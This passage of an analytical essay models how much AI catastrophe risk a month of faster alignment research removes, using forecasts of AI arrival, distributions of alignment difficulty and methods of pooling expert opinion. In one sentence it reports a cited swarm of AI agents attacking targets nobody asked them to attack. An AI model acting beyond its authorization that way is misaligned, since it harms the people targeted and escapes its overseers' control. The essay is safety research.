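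Combining medians from separate questions can give inconsistent dates. Metaculus has a median of September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI and a median of 28 months from then to superintelligence. Adding the two puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the site's median for an ordinary general AI. One reason is that different people answered the questions. Another is that when two uncertain periods have long right tails, the median of their sum is usually longer than the sum of their medians, so it is safer to combine whole distributions.

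### When a forecast gets shorter

Earlier in 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI was February 2033, with a 50% chance that it would arrive between March 2029 and June 2041. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog shows that the median was the same on September 4. It has since moved more than two years earlier. How this changes the value of a month of faster alignment research depends on when the researchers will finish.

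| Research due to finish | Earlier forecast | Latest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |
| Early 2030 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 2032 | 0.5 points | 0.35 points |

The shorter forecast shifts probability from later months to earlier ones. Under this forecast, dangerous AI has probably arrived by 2032, so speeding up a project due to finish then is worth about a third less per month than under the longer forecast, even though the people running it may feel more urgency.

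The same trade-off made the gain from speeding up the forty-year plan largest at a yearly risk of about 2 percent. For any constant monthly chance k that AI arrives, given that it hasn't arrived yet, the density at a finishing date T months away is:

k × e^(−kT)

Finishing the research a month sooner removes the most risk when k = 1/T, meaning that the average wait for AI equals the time the researchers need. If the research will take five years, a month removes 0.41 points of risk when the median arrival is ten years away, 0.61 points when it is three and a half years away (the maximum), and 0.18 points when it is one year away.

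### A constant chance or a peak

Few forecasters think the chance of dangerous AI arriving is constant over time. They might expect a roughly constant chance if they think AI depends on one unpredictable insight, but those who extrapolate a trend will expect AI around the time the trend reaches the required level, so their probability density for the arrival date will have a peak.

The AI Futures Project gives a simple extrapolation of this sort. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI currently multiplies programmers' productivity by 2, that the multiplier's excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a multiplier of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028. A doubling time of three and a half months would move the date to November 2027, and one of seven months would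 move it to early 2029. The forecast can't be more precise than the estimates of these numbers, which are hard to measure. In the April version of the group's full model, replacing two of Kokotajlo's inputs with Lifland's estimates moved Kokotajlo's date from June 2028 to December 2029.

Two forecasts with the same median, four years from now, illustrate the effect of a forecast's shape. One has a constant monthly chance of arrival. The other is a bell curve with a standard deviation of one year.

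| Researchers finish in | Constant chance | Peaked forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 points | 0.04 points |
| 2 years | 1.0 point | 0.4 points |
| 4 years | 0.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 6 years | 0.5 points | 0.4 points |
| 8 years | 0.4 points | almost 0 |

Under the constant forecast, the density is highest today and declines slowly, so being wrong by a year about when alignment research will finish changes the estimate of risk removed by only about a sixth. Under the peaked forecast, a month of faster research removes more than seven times as much risk if the research finishes in four years as it does if the research finishes in six. People who expect a peak therefore need to know the finishing date fairly precisely, although it is the date they know least about.

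Under the constant-chance forecast, the chance that dangerous AI arrives in the next year is still 16 percent after three years without it. Under the peaked forecast, that chance starts near zero and rises to about 41 percent over the same three years. An estimate of the value of a month based on the peaked forecast can therefore go out of date even if nothing surprising happens.

Most published forecasts fall between these shapes. They put a lot of probability on the next few years and then have a long tail, to allow for the possibility that the trends run into an obstacle. In such a forecast, the peak determines how much risk a one-month speedup removes for research that will finish soon, and the tail determines this for slow projects such as Benson-Tilsen's.

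### Whether work counts for more if AI comes soon

The calculation treats every averted catastrophe as equally valuable and leaves out how much a particular person could do in each world. The value of averting a catastrophe and a person's ability to help may both depend on when AI arrives. Leverage is how much good a given amount of work or money would do *if* AI arrived at a particular time. Anyone choosing what to work on needs to know both the leverage at that time and how likely AI is to arrive then.

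The argument for concentrating on early arrival is that the people already in the field would matter more. Governments and large donors would have had little time to get involved, so some of the best opportunities would still be open. Safety researchers also have close ties to the companies now in the lead, and might lose the influence this gives them if governments took over AI development or Chinese companies moved ahead. The risk is also probably higher if dangerous AI arrives early, so there would be more of it to remove.

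Later arrival has its own advantages, because money, trained researchers and knowledge have time to accumulate. Takeoff would probably be slower too, which could give researchers a long period to use many AI assistants that are capable but not yet dangerous. But other people would also join the field in those extra years, and they might solve the easier problems first. Early arrival might instead be safer, because today's AI learns from human writing and so starts with a good understanding of human values, which a later kind of AI might lack.

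The arrival date also affects how good the future would be without an AI takeover. A sudden transition makes it easier for a small group to seize power. A very late one leaves more years for wars and engineered pandemics, and may give authoritarian governments more influence over the result. So a date in between, perhaps 2035, might offer the best future. Suppose a future without takeover is worth 40 percent more if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027. If the two dates were equally likely, someone should plan for 2027 only if their work would remove at least 40 percent more risk in that case than in the 2035 case.

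An experienced alignment researcher who can start today could plausibly pass that test. A donor with billions probably couldn't, because there aren't enough good projects to fund within a year and new ones take time to build. The researcher should therefore give extra weight to the early months in the integral, and the donor to the later ones. But the weights are guesses, and an adjustment of 40 percent is small compared with the differences between the arrival forecasts.

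## The second input: how much alignment work is needed

Nobody has yet aligned an AI far more capable than its developers, so there is no record of how long such work takes. People also disagree about what unit to measure the work in and how to tell when it is done. Forecasts of when dangerous AI arrives rest on better data, because forecasters can extrapolate the length of the tasks AI completes and compare their old predictions with what happened.

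*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) explains why the last disagreement is the hardest to settle. As long as a person can read through what a model did and tell whether it misbehaved, researchers can try a fix, check it and try again. They lose that check once the model is smarter than its overseers, because its faults may be too subtle for anyone to notice. Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, thought in November 2025 that most current models were pretty well aligned, but counted this as success on the easy version of the problem. Researchers can therefore agree that a model behaves well and still disagree about whether alignment is nearly finished or has hardly begun.

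### Years, researcher-years and levels

The simplest unit of alignment work is the calendar year at the present pace of research, since the formula needs a date. But the pace changes. Work that would take ten years at today's pace would take about five if the field doubled in size tomorrow and its output doubled too.

Researcher-years avoid this by counting the work itself. In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, Dearnaley (2026) had AI models roughly estimate how much work some famous efforts took, to compare them with alignment.

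| Effort | Researcher-years | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000–30,000 | About 200 years |
| The Apollo program and the rocketry behind it | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
| P versus NP | 6,000–60,000 in total | Unsolved after 55 years |
| Alignment so far | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Its total is a guess at how much work settling the question will take, and mathematicians have so far done at most about a tenth of the upper figure. The range for alignment is wide partly because ChatGPT tended to give higher estimates than Claude, for reasons Dearnaley couldn't find.

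Dearnaley concludes that alignment is probably more work than steam engine safety and less than Apollo, and guesses that researchers have done 10 to 20 percent of it. Dividing the work so far by that fraction gives a total of 18,000 to 270,000 researcher-years, a fifteenfold range even within one person's estimate.

The comparisons come from a diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic with five levels of difficulty: trivial, steam engine, Apollo, P versus NP and impossible. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) divides the same spectrum more finely. Levels are easier to argue about than numbers, but they are hard to convert into dates. Dearnaley estimates that P versus NP needs about as much work as steam engine safety and far less than Apollo. P versus NP still ranks above Apollo because very few people are able to work on it, so a government couldn't finish it sooner by spending more.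 If very few people are able to work on alignment too, dividing the remaining work by the number of researchers gives a date that is much too early.

### Equal odds for every tenfold range

Someone who doesn't know whether alignment needs three more years or three hundred can express that uncertainty as a log-uniform distribution, which is flat on a logarithmic scale, so every tenfold range of difficulty has the same probability. If the work could take between 1 and 1,000 years at the present pace, there is a one in three chance each that it takes 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100 years, or 100 to 1,000 years.

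Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed this distribution for research problems in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. The post uses the fixed-work model under another name, with a threshold for the amount of work needed. It suggests using the distribution when no tenfold range should get more than about a 30 percent chance. A range of 1 to 1,000 years puts a third of the probability in each tenfold range, which is slightly above that limit.

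If the shortest possible time is x years and the longest is y, the chance of finishing within T years is:

ln(T/x) / ln(y/x)

Suppose dangerous AI will arrive exactly T years from now. (The general formula averages over all the possible arrival dates.) Finishing a month sooner then lowers the chance of being late by the slope of this curve, divided by 12:

gain per month = 1 / (12 · T · ln(y/x))

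With a range of 1 to 1,000 years, ln(y/x) is 6.91. If the AI arrives in five years, the researchers have a 23 percent chance of finishing in time. An extra month raises that chance by 1/(12 × 5 × 6.91), or about 1/415, which is **0.24 percentage points**.

The two ends of the range, which look like the most arbitrary part of this calculation, affect the gain less than one might expect because only their logarithm enters. Raising the upper end from 1,000 years to 10,000 lowers the gain to 0.18 points, and cutting it to 100 years raises the gain to 0.36. The arrival date matters more, since moving it from five years to ten halves the gain from 0.24 points to 0.12.

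### Diminishing returns

That halving is a case of a more general argument in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015). When people are very unsure how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it grows roughly with the logarithm of the total work. Going from 1,000 researcher-years to 2,000 adds as much probability as going from 10,000 to 20,000. One more researcher-year therefore adds a probability proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work done by the deadline. Returns diminish even though the problem is solved only when the final piece of work is done, because each further researcher-year covers a smaller fraction, on a logarithmic scale, of the range in which the threshold might lie.

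Cotton-Barratt used this to compare work for a world where human-level AI came within 20 years with work for one where it took 20 to 70 years. He used estimates from a handful of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. By their median estimates, the early world was only 0.22 times as likely as the later one, but current work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and the later world would have ten times as much work done in total. Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so an extra unit of work aimed at early AI was worth about three times as much as one aimed at later AI. The individual estimates varied enough to reverse this result.

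A second version of the model assumes that work attracts more work, so adding 1 percent to the field today leaves it permanently 1 percent larger. In that version, the gain is about 50 percent larger in the later world. Growth also affects the log-uniform case. Suppose researchers have done 10,000 researcher-years of alignment work, the total doubles every three years, and the amount needed is log-uniform between 10,000 and 10 million. Ten doublings cover that thousandfold range in 30 years, and the amount needed is equally likely to fall within each doubling. The gain is then about 0.28 points per month whether AI arrives in two years or in twenty. The previous calculation measured work in years at the present pace, which makes the gain fall as T increases, but the gain need not fall if the field is growing.

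Some evidence from outside AI supports logarithmic returns. In an essay on whole research fields, Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of new drugs approved each year in the United States stayed about level while spending on finding them grew exponentially, though picking the easy discoveries first may be only part of the reason. Returns seem not to be logarithmic at the beginning and end of a field. One study that counted first-rate contributors found logarithmic growth in mature fields but square-root growth in young ones. With square-root growth, four times as much work halves the value of the next unit, whereas with logarithmic growth it quarters it. Alignment may still be young enough for square-root growth to apply, although a count of contributors is a doubtful measure of progress.

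### Other shapes

The log-uniform distribution is flawed because it starts abruptly. With a range of 1 to 1,000 years, it gives the research no chance of finishing in month twelve and its highest chance in month thirteen. A lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, removes this jump. An exponential distribution gives the research the same chance of finishing in every month, provided it hasn't finished already. That would suit a problem that depends on a single unpredictable insight, where twenty years of failure leave researchers no closer to a solution.

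The table compares the gain per month for these shapes. On the logarithmic scale, the lognormal has the same center and spread as the log-uniform, and all three shapes have a median of about 32 years. The last column sets aside half the probability, as explained below.

| AI arrives in | Log-uniform | Lognormal | Exponential | Log-uniform with lumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.60 points | 0.32 points | 0.17 points | 0.30 points |
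| 5 years | 0.24 points | 0.22 points | 0.16 points | 0.12 points |
| 10 years | 0.12 points | 0.14 points | 0.15 points | 0.06 points |
| 20 years | 0.06 points | 0.08 points | 0.12 points | 0.03 points |
| 50 years | 0.02 points | 0.03 points | 0.06 points | 0.01 points |

The choice among the smooth distributions hardly matters for arrival in five or ten years, but for arrival in two years the log-uniform gives more than three times the exponential's figure. Many current forecasts put a lot of probability on arrival that early. The lognormal seems the most sensible default for such early dates, because its high values don't depend on where somebody chose to start the range.

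The Global Priorities Project also describes a Pareto distribution, which follows if all we know about a problem is how much work has failed to solve it. After z units of failed work, the next unit has a chance of α/z of solving the problem, where α sets how quickly the probability falls as difficulty rises. If α is 1, adding 1 percent to all past alignment work has about a 1 percent chance of solving the problem. A log-uniform distribution that extends to a thousand times the work so far gives 0.14 percent. But the Pareto distribution implies that a solution could come at any moment, and most people who work on a hard problem can tell that they won't solve it within the next few hours.

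Other knowledge can produce a spike in the distribution. If there is a slow but dependable way to solve a problem, probability should be concentrated at the time this method takes, because the work will never need longer. Someone who trusted Benson-Tilsen's plan to raise human intelligence would put a spike at about 40 years instead of a tail that runs to 1,000. A final stage of known length sets a minimum. If testing a finished method always takes two years, the distribution should have no probability before year two.

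### Already easy enough, or out of reach

Some of the probability may not belong on any future date, because existing methods may already be good enough, or alignment may be impossible or so hard that no one will manage it within any relevant period. An extra month makes no difference in any of these cases.

Suppose the first possibility has a 20 percent chance and the second 30 percent. The remaining 50 percent is spread over 1 to 1,000 years, so if AI arrives in five years, the gain is half of 0.24, or 0.12 points per month. Similarly, a comment under the Global Priorities Project post notes that if a problem has a chance p of being solvable, work on it is worth p times what it would be worth if a solution were certain to exist.

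The split of the 50 percent between the two lumps doesn't affect the gain, but it greatly affects the risk. With 20 percent on easy and 30 on hopeless, the research has a 68 percent chance of being late. With 45 percent on easy and 5 on hopeless, the chance is 43 percent. An optimist and a pessimist can therefore agree on how much risk a month removes if they give the same probability to the cases in between.

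Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) drew the same distinctions. In the optimistic scenarios, existing techniques were largely sufficient. The intermediate ones required a substantial scientific and engineering effort. In the pessimistic ones, nobody could control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build it. The company took no strong position on which was right, and aimed its research mostly at the intermediate scenarios, where it thought research was most likely to change the outcome. Olah's diagram later showed Anthropic's views as a curve with two peaks. Dearnaley describes the main peak as lying between steam engine and Apollo and the smaller one as near impossible.

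More research would normally shrink one of the lumps, because each year of work that fails to solve a problem rules out the possibility that it was easy. But this holds only if the researchers would have recognized success, and in alignment they might not. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. Both lumps could therefore remain until the arrival date.

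### What informed people say

Some researchers now put most of their probability on alignment being easy. In early 2026, Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* collected several such views. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job because current strategies seemed likely to be enough, and argued that companies can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes. David Dalrymple, a program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

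If the risk without any more progress is 5 to 8 percent, as Dalrymple estimates, then all future alignment research together can remove at most 8 percentage points. Spreading those points over 1 to 1,000 years of research as before, and assuming AI arrives in five years, gives a reduction of about 0.02 points for one month. Garriga-Alonso's view implies a reduction close to zero.

Others in the same article object that the easy period is still going on. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says researchers are working in "easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects many methods to stop working once they are. Hubinger writes in the essay that there is little evidence to rule out a difficulty on the scale of Apollo, but is somewhat skeptical that alignment is as hard as P versus NP. The reassuring estimates also predate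 some of the bad news. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) cites a swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and calls for the whole industry to slow development.

The essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, contains the most direct recent claim about how much time is needed. Amodei writes that if slowing down bought "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities, and developers used it for alignment, they could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. On that view, a year of alignment work is worth far more in 2027 than in 2023, which is another reason to distrust distributions that weight every year equally. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier,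 Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added that the right choices could make AI's risks "very small".

Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project on December 1 that very small risk requires "many years of slowdown". The group doesn't think people are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even allowing for companies' plans to have AI speed up the research. This doesn't quite contradict Amodei's September claim, because two years could greatly reduce a large risk without making it very small. But Lifland takes the November essay to imply that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough to make the risk very small, and the two clearly disagree about that.

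There is little survey evidence on how much work is needed, and it is old. The two dates collected in 2022 were 2037, from the London gathering, and 2060, from the survey behind the race simulation. They are now about 10 and 33 years away.

### Two views as distributions

Neither Amodei nor Lifland has published a difficulty distribution, so the two below are one interpretation of what they wrote. Both are lognormal with the same spread on the logarithmic scale, so they differ only in how long the work is expected to take at the present pace.

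For Amodei, the median time needed for alignment research is two and a half years, with a 10 percent chance that it takes more than six. If dangerous AI arrives in two years, there is a 63 percent chance that the research won't be finished in time. One extra year lowers this to 40 percent and two extra years lower it to 25 percent, which seems consistent with "greatly reduce".

Lifland's median estimate is six years, with a 10 percent chance that more than about fifteen are needed. With this estimate, two extra years lower the chance of being late only from 94 to 72 percent, and lowering it to 10 percent takes a delay of nearly 13 years.

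| Dangerous AI arrives in | Amodei: chance of being late | Amodei: gain per month | Lifland: chance of being late | Lifland: gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 63% | 2.3 points | 94% | 0.7 points |
| 4 years | 25% | 0.9 points | 72% | 1.0 point |
| 8 years | 5% | 0.15 points | 34% | 0.5 points |

If AI arrives in two years, a month is worth about three times as much on the first reading as on the second, because on the first the research is probably close to done by then. If AI arrives in eight years, a month is worth more than three times as much on the second reading, because on the first the research has almost certainly finished already. The second reading also departs from the rule of diminishing returns. The gain per month rises until about three and a half years from now and then falls, so the first months of a slowdown would remove less risk than the months that follow.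 Logarithmic returns describe people who don't know the order of magnitude of the work needed, so they don't apply to someone who is fairly sure it will take several years.

Multiplying these chances of being late by c converts them into catastrophe risk. Transformer reports that Amodei has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. If that is the risk when AI arrives in two years, c is 25/63, or about 0.4, and speeding up research by a month removes 0.9 percentage points of risk instead of 2.3.

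The reading of Lifland fits poorly with the AI Futures Project's worked example of a slowdown, which implies nearly 3 points per month, while the distribution above never gives more than 1. A slowdown close to the arrival date may be more productive than a year at the present pace, because researchers would have much better AI to study and to help them. Or the group may expect researchers to deal with the easier dangers in the first year and the rest over the many years after it. In that case, the distribution should have more probability on the next year or two and a longer tail.

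## How the widths of the two distributions change the answer

In the illustrative example, the gap had a mean of 3 years and a standard deviation, s, of 5 years, and a month of faster research reduced the risk of catastrophe by 0.56 percentage points. The table shows the reduction for different values of s, with the mean gap kept at 3 years. The last column instead uses a mean gap of zero, so that the research and the AI are due at the same time on average.

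| s, in years | Chance of being late, mean gap 3 years | Gain per month, mean gap 3 years | Gain per month, mean gap zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.04 points | 3.32 points |
| 2 | 93% | 0.54 points | 1.66 points |
| 2.5 | 88% | 0.65 points | 1.33 points |
| 3 | 84% | 0.67 points | 1.11 points |
| 5 | 73% | 0.56 points | 0.66 points |
| 10 | 62% | 0.32 points | 0.33 points |
| 20 | 56% | 0.16 points | 0.17 points |

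These are falls in the chance of being late, before multiplying by c, the chance that late research leads to catastrophe.

With a mean gap of 3 years and s at 1 year, the researchers are almost certain to be late, usually by two to four years. A close race is three standard deviations from the mean, so an extra month almost never matters. Widening the curve at first makes close races more likely. Once the curve is wide enough that gaps near zero are no longer unusual, widening it further moves probability out to gaps of ten or twenty years in either direction, and close races become rarer again.

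A month of faster alignment research can therefore remove nearly the same amount of risk at very different widths, such as 0.54 points at s = 2 and 0.56 points at s = 5.

### Where the peak lies

The gain is proportional to the density of the gap at zero. The logarithm of that density is:

−m²/(2s²) − ln s − ½ ln(2π)

Differentiating with respect to s gives:

m²/s³ − 1/s = (m² − s²)/s³

This is positive when s is smaller than the mean gap and negative when it is larger, so the gain peaks where s equals the mean gap (or its absolute value, if the research is early on average). Substituting s = m into the density gives a peak of 1/(m√(2πe)) per year, or about 2.02/m percentage points per month, with m in years.

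If both distributions are bell curves and the research is expected to be three years late, the formula gives at most 0.67 points per month, whatever their widths. For it to give 3 points per month, the two average dates must be within about eight months of each other, or closer if c is less than 1.

When the mean gap is zero, the exponential equals 1 and the gain is 3.32/s points per month. There is no peak, and narrowing either forecast always raises the gain, because all the probability it moves goes toward a close race. (The approximation breaks down when s is only a few months, since the density then changes noticeably within the month itself.)

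With no uncertainty, one month of faster research would remove 100 percentage points of risk if the researchers were going to miss the deadline by less than a month, and zero otherwise. People make nearly the same all-or-nothing estimate when they treat a best guess about difficulty as fact. If they guess that some extra work will finish the job in time, they greatly overrate that work. If they guess that it will still fall short, they may dismiss work that has a fair chance of mattering, because the problem could be easier than they think.

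### The wider forecast dominates

The variances of the two forecasts add, so the wider forecast accounts for most of the gap's width. If one forecast's standard deviation is a third of the other's, including the narrower forecast makes s only about 5 percent larger than it would be with the wider one alone.

Suppose the standard deviations are 2 years for the arrival date and 10 years for the finishing date, with the mean gap still at 3 years. One month of faster research then removes 0.31 percentage points of risk. Removing all uncertainty about the arrival date, without changing its mean, raises this to 0.32. Halving the standard deviation of the finishing date instead raises it to 0.53. Moving the mean arrival date two years earlier lowers the figure only from 0.31 to 0.29, because the gap's distribution is so wide that its curve is nearly flat around zero.

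This is roughly the current situation for anyone whose difficulty distribution covers several orders of magnitude. An hour spent studying how much alignment work remains would probably improve the estimate more than an hour studying arrival dates.

### Lognormal dates

Wide forecasts need a shape that puts no probability in the past, such as the lognormal, and there is an exact formula for two lognormal dates. Write μ_A and μ_D for the natural logarithms of the median arrival and finishing dates, in years from now, and τ_A and τ_D for the log-widths (the standard deviations of the logarithms). With independent dates:

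gain ≈ δ × exp(−(μ_D − μ_A)²/2τ²) / (τ√(2π)) × exp(−μ* + v/2)

τ² = τ_A² + τ_D²

μ* = (μ_A·τ_D² + μ_D·τ_A²)/τ²

v = τ_A²·τ_D²/τ²

The formula follows from substituting x = ln t into the integral. Each density becomes a bell curve in x, divided by t. Since dt = t·dx, one of the two factors of 1/t cancels and the other remains. The product of the two bell curves is a constant times a third bell curve, with mean μ* and variance v. The constant is the middle factor of the formula, and the last factor is the average of 1/t, or e^(−x), over the third curve.

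The middle factor is the earlier result for bell curves, applied to the ratio of the two dates instead of their difference. The last factor converts that result into calendar time. A month is a larger fraction of two years than of twenty, so a month gained removes more risk if the close races come early.

With medians of 5 and 8 years and log-widths of 0.6 and 0.8, τ is exactly 1, the middle factor is 0.357 and the last factor is 0.189 per year. Their product is 0.068 per year, or **0.56 points per month**. The bell curves happen to give the same result. The next table changes only the log-width of the finishing date.

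| Log-width of finishing date | Two-thirds of the probability lies between | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.5 and 9.8 years | 0.53 points |
| 0.4 | 5.4 and 11.9 years | 0.57 points |
| 0.8 | 3.6 and 17.8 years | 0.56 points |
| 1.2 | 2.4 and 26.6 years | 0.49 points |
| 2 | 1.1 and 59 years | 0.35 points |
| 3 | 0.4 and 161 years | 0.25 points |

As the finishing forecast widens, the gain again rises and then falls, though gently. Increasing its log-width from 0.8 to 2 nearly halves the middle factor, from 0.357 to 0.186. The last factor makes up some of the loss by rising from 0.189 to 0.227, because the finishing forecast is now so wide that the close races cluster around the arrival forecast, which is the earlier of the two. Halving the width of the wider forecast again changes the gain more. When the log-width for finishing is 2, halving it raises the gain from 0.35 to 0.53,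 while halving the log-width for arrival lowers the gain to 0.33.

"Widening" a skewed distribution is ambiguous because either the median or the mean can stay fixed. The table holds the median at 8 years, so the mean finishing date rises from 11 years to 59 as the log-width goes from 0.8 to 2. Holding the mean at 11 years instead would lower the median to a year and a half. The gain is 0.35 points either way, but the research has a 59 percent chance of being late with the median fixed and a 28 percent chance with the mean fixed.

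### When the two dates are linked

So far the dates have been independent. If they have a correlation ρ, the variance of the gap becomes:

s² = σ_A² + σ_D² − 2ρσ_Aσ_D

A positive correlation narrows the distribution of the gap between the two dates, because when one date comes early, the other tends to as well. In the illustrative example, the standard deviations are 3 and 4 years, so 2σ_Aσ_D is 24.

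| Correlation ρ | s, in years | Chance of being late | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 6.1 | 69% | 0.48 points |
| 0 | 5 | 73% | 0.56 points |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 80% | 0.65 points |
| 0.67 | 3 | 84% | 0.67 points |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 95% | 0.48 points |
| 1 | 1 | 99.9% | 0.04 points |

The peak is again where s equals the mean gap. Beyond it, the two dates move together so closely that the researchers are almost always late, even if they finish a month sooner.

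The main reason to expect a positive correlation is that alignment research may need frontier models. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes two ways it might. Results from weak systems often don't carry over to strong ones, so researchers need to study strong ones. Capable AI could also do some of the research, as OpenAI planned when it set out to build an automated alignment researcher. In both cases, anything that makes dangerous AI arrive sooner also gives researchers the tools for making it safe sooner.

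Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the claim, made by people who want to race, that this means slowing down gains little. If AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of frontier models before the next one replaces it, so less safety work is complete at every level of capability. The finishing date for safety work comes forward, but by less than the arrival date.

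The illustrative example uses a correlation of 0.5. If the AI arrives a year earlier than expected, the researchers finish eight months earlier on average, so they lose four months relative to the AI.

Whether that link is causal doesn't affect the formula, but it does affect how much a policy of delaying AI would help. A month of faster research is worth 0.65 points in either case. Delaying AI by a month is also worth 0.65 points if the dates are correlated only because an outside event, such as a recession, would affect both. But if researchers are waiting for the models, a month's delay to AI also delays their research by two-thirds of a month, so it is worth only 0.22 points.

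There are also reasons why the two dates might move in opposite directions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that competition that speeds up AI pulls people and computing power away from safety work. The AI would then arrive sooner and the research would finish later. A cautious government might delay the AI and speed up the research. How the AI is built could matter too. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, gives the example of AI built by copying a human brain in software, which might be easy to align because it would start with human values. If copying a brain takes longer than the present approach, the AI would arrive late and the alignment research would finish early.

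A moderate positive correlation seems the best guess, since the leading companies plan to use their models for alignment research. In this example, any correlation between −0.5 and 0.9 gives a gain between 0.48 and 0.67 points, so the exact value matters little compared with the other uncertainties.

### Averaging opinions

People disagree about the inputs, and putting a compromise forecast into the formula can give a badly wrong answer.

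Suppose two camps are equally likely to be right, and each is confident enough to set s at 1 year. One thinks the research will be on time on average, and the other thinks it will be five years late. A month of faster research removes 3.32 points of risk if the first camp is right and almost none if the second is. Since we don't know which is right, the expected reduction is the average, 1.66 points.

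A compromise forecast could be a single bell curve with the same overall mean (2.5 years) and variance (7.25). Of that variance, 1 comes from the spread within each camp and 6.25 from the disagreement between them. This curve gives 0.80 points, less than half the right answer, because it puts most of its probability on gaps that neither camp expects.

Another way to compromise is to average each of the camps' quantiles, such as their medians and their 10th percentiles. For two bell curves of the same width, the result is a bell curve of that width halfway between them, which here gives 0.15 points. These errors don't always go in the same direction, either. In the last column of the next table, one camp expects the research to be three years early and another expects it to be three years late.

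| Method | Camps: on time, 5 years late | Camps: 3 years early, 3 years late |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate for each camp, then average | 1.66 points | 0.04 points |
| One bell curve, same mean and variance | 0.80 points | 1.05 points |
| Average the quantiles | 0.15 points | 3.32 points |

In the last column, both camps agree that a month of faster alignment research removes almost no risk. Averaging their quantiles produces a forecast of a tie, which neither camp expects, and overstates the risk removed about ninetyfold.

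Calculating the gain for each camp and then averaging works because the gain is linear in the joint distribution of the two dates. If each camp has a 50 percent chance of being right, the density of the gap at zero is the average of the two camps' densities there. The gain isn't linear in the mean or the standard deviation, so averaging those first gives a different result.

Statisticians call the mixture of the camps' probabilities a linear opinion pool. According to the review *Forecast combinations* (2022), the pool's variance is larger than the average of the individual variances whenever the forecasters' means differ. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) compares the two approaches on bell curves centered on 1 and 3. Mixing the probabilities gives a curve with two peaks, while averaging the quantiles gives a curve with one peak in between.

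Some researchers defend averaging quantiles because it gives sharper forecasts. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* proves that the quantile average has the same mean as the pool and always a lower variance, and argues that it can be the better forecast even when the pool is already overconfident. But Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, examined 49 studies of expert judgment and found that a standard test would reject the quantile average as statistically inaccurate in 28 of them. For the value of a month, losing the second peak is the bigger problem, because the whole answer depends on the density at one point.

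Opinion on AI risk seems to divide into camps. In Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the people least familiar with AI safety were the least worried about a catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the survey found two polarized groups, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

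Such groups would disagree about c as well as about the dates, so the calculation has to pair each group's c with that group's forecast. If the group that expects the research on time puts c at 10 percent, and the group that expects it five years late puts c at 90 percent, a month of faster research removes 0.17 percentage points of catastrophe risk. Averaging c to 50 percent first would give 0.83 points, which is five times too high.

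Each expert's two dates have to stay together for the same reason. Suppose half of the experts think both AI and finished alignment are 3 years away, the other half think both are 13 years away, and s is 1 year for all of them. Every expert then values a month at 3.32 points. A simulation that draws the arrival date from one expert and the finishing date from another will pair an early date with a late one half the time, and will give an average of 1.66 points.

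*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* surveyed 42 people on the probability of each step on the path to catastrophe, then ran 5,000 simulations. For each step, each simulation picked one person's answer at random, then multiplied the chosen answers together. This method multiplies before it averages, but the essay describes it as "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

Its headline result, a 1.6 percent risk, is the geometric mean of the simulation runs, which a few very low results pull down sharply. The ordinary mean is perhaps around 15 percent. About half the runs come out below 3 percent, and about one in twenty at 50 percent or more. Someone who is unsure which run resembles the real world should use the ordinary mean as the chance of catastrophe. Using the geometric mean for the value of a month would be worse still. Averaging the camp that expects the research on time with the camp that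 expects it five years late would then give 0.006 points instead of 1.66.

The same mistake can occur with a single input. The logarithmic model of diminishing returns divides by r, the total work done by the deadline, but Cotton-Barratt notes that it should use the expected value of 1/r. If r is equally likely to be 10,000 or 100,000 researcher-years, the average of 1/r is about three times as large as 1 divided by the average of r.

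### What a width expresses

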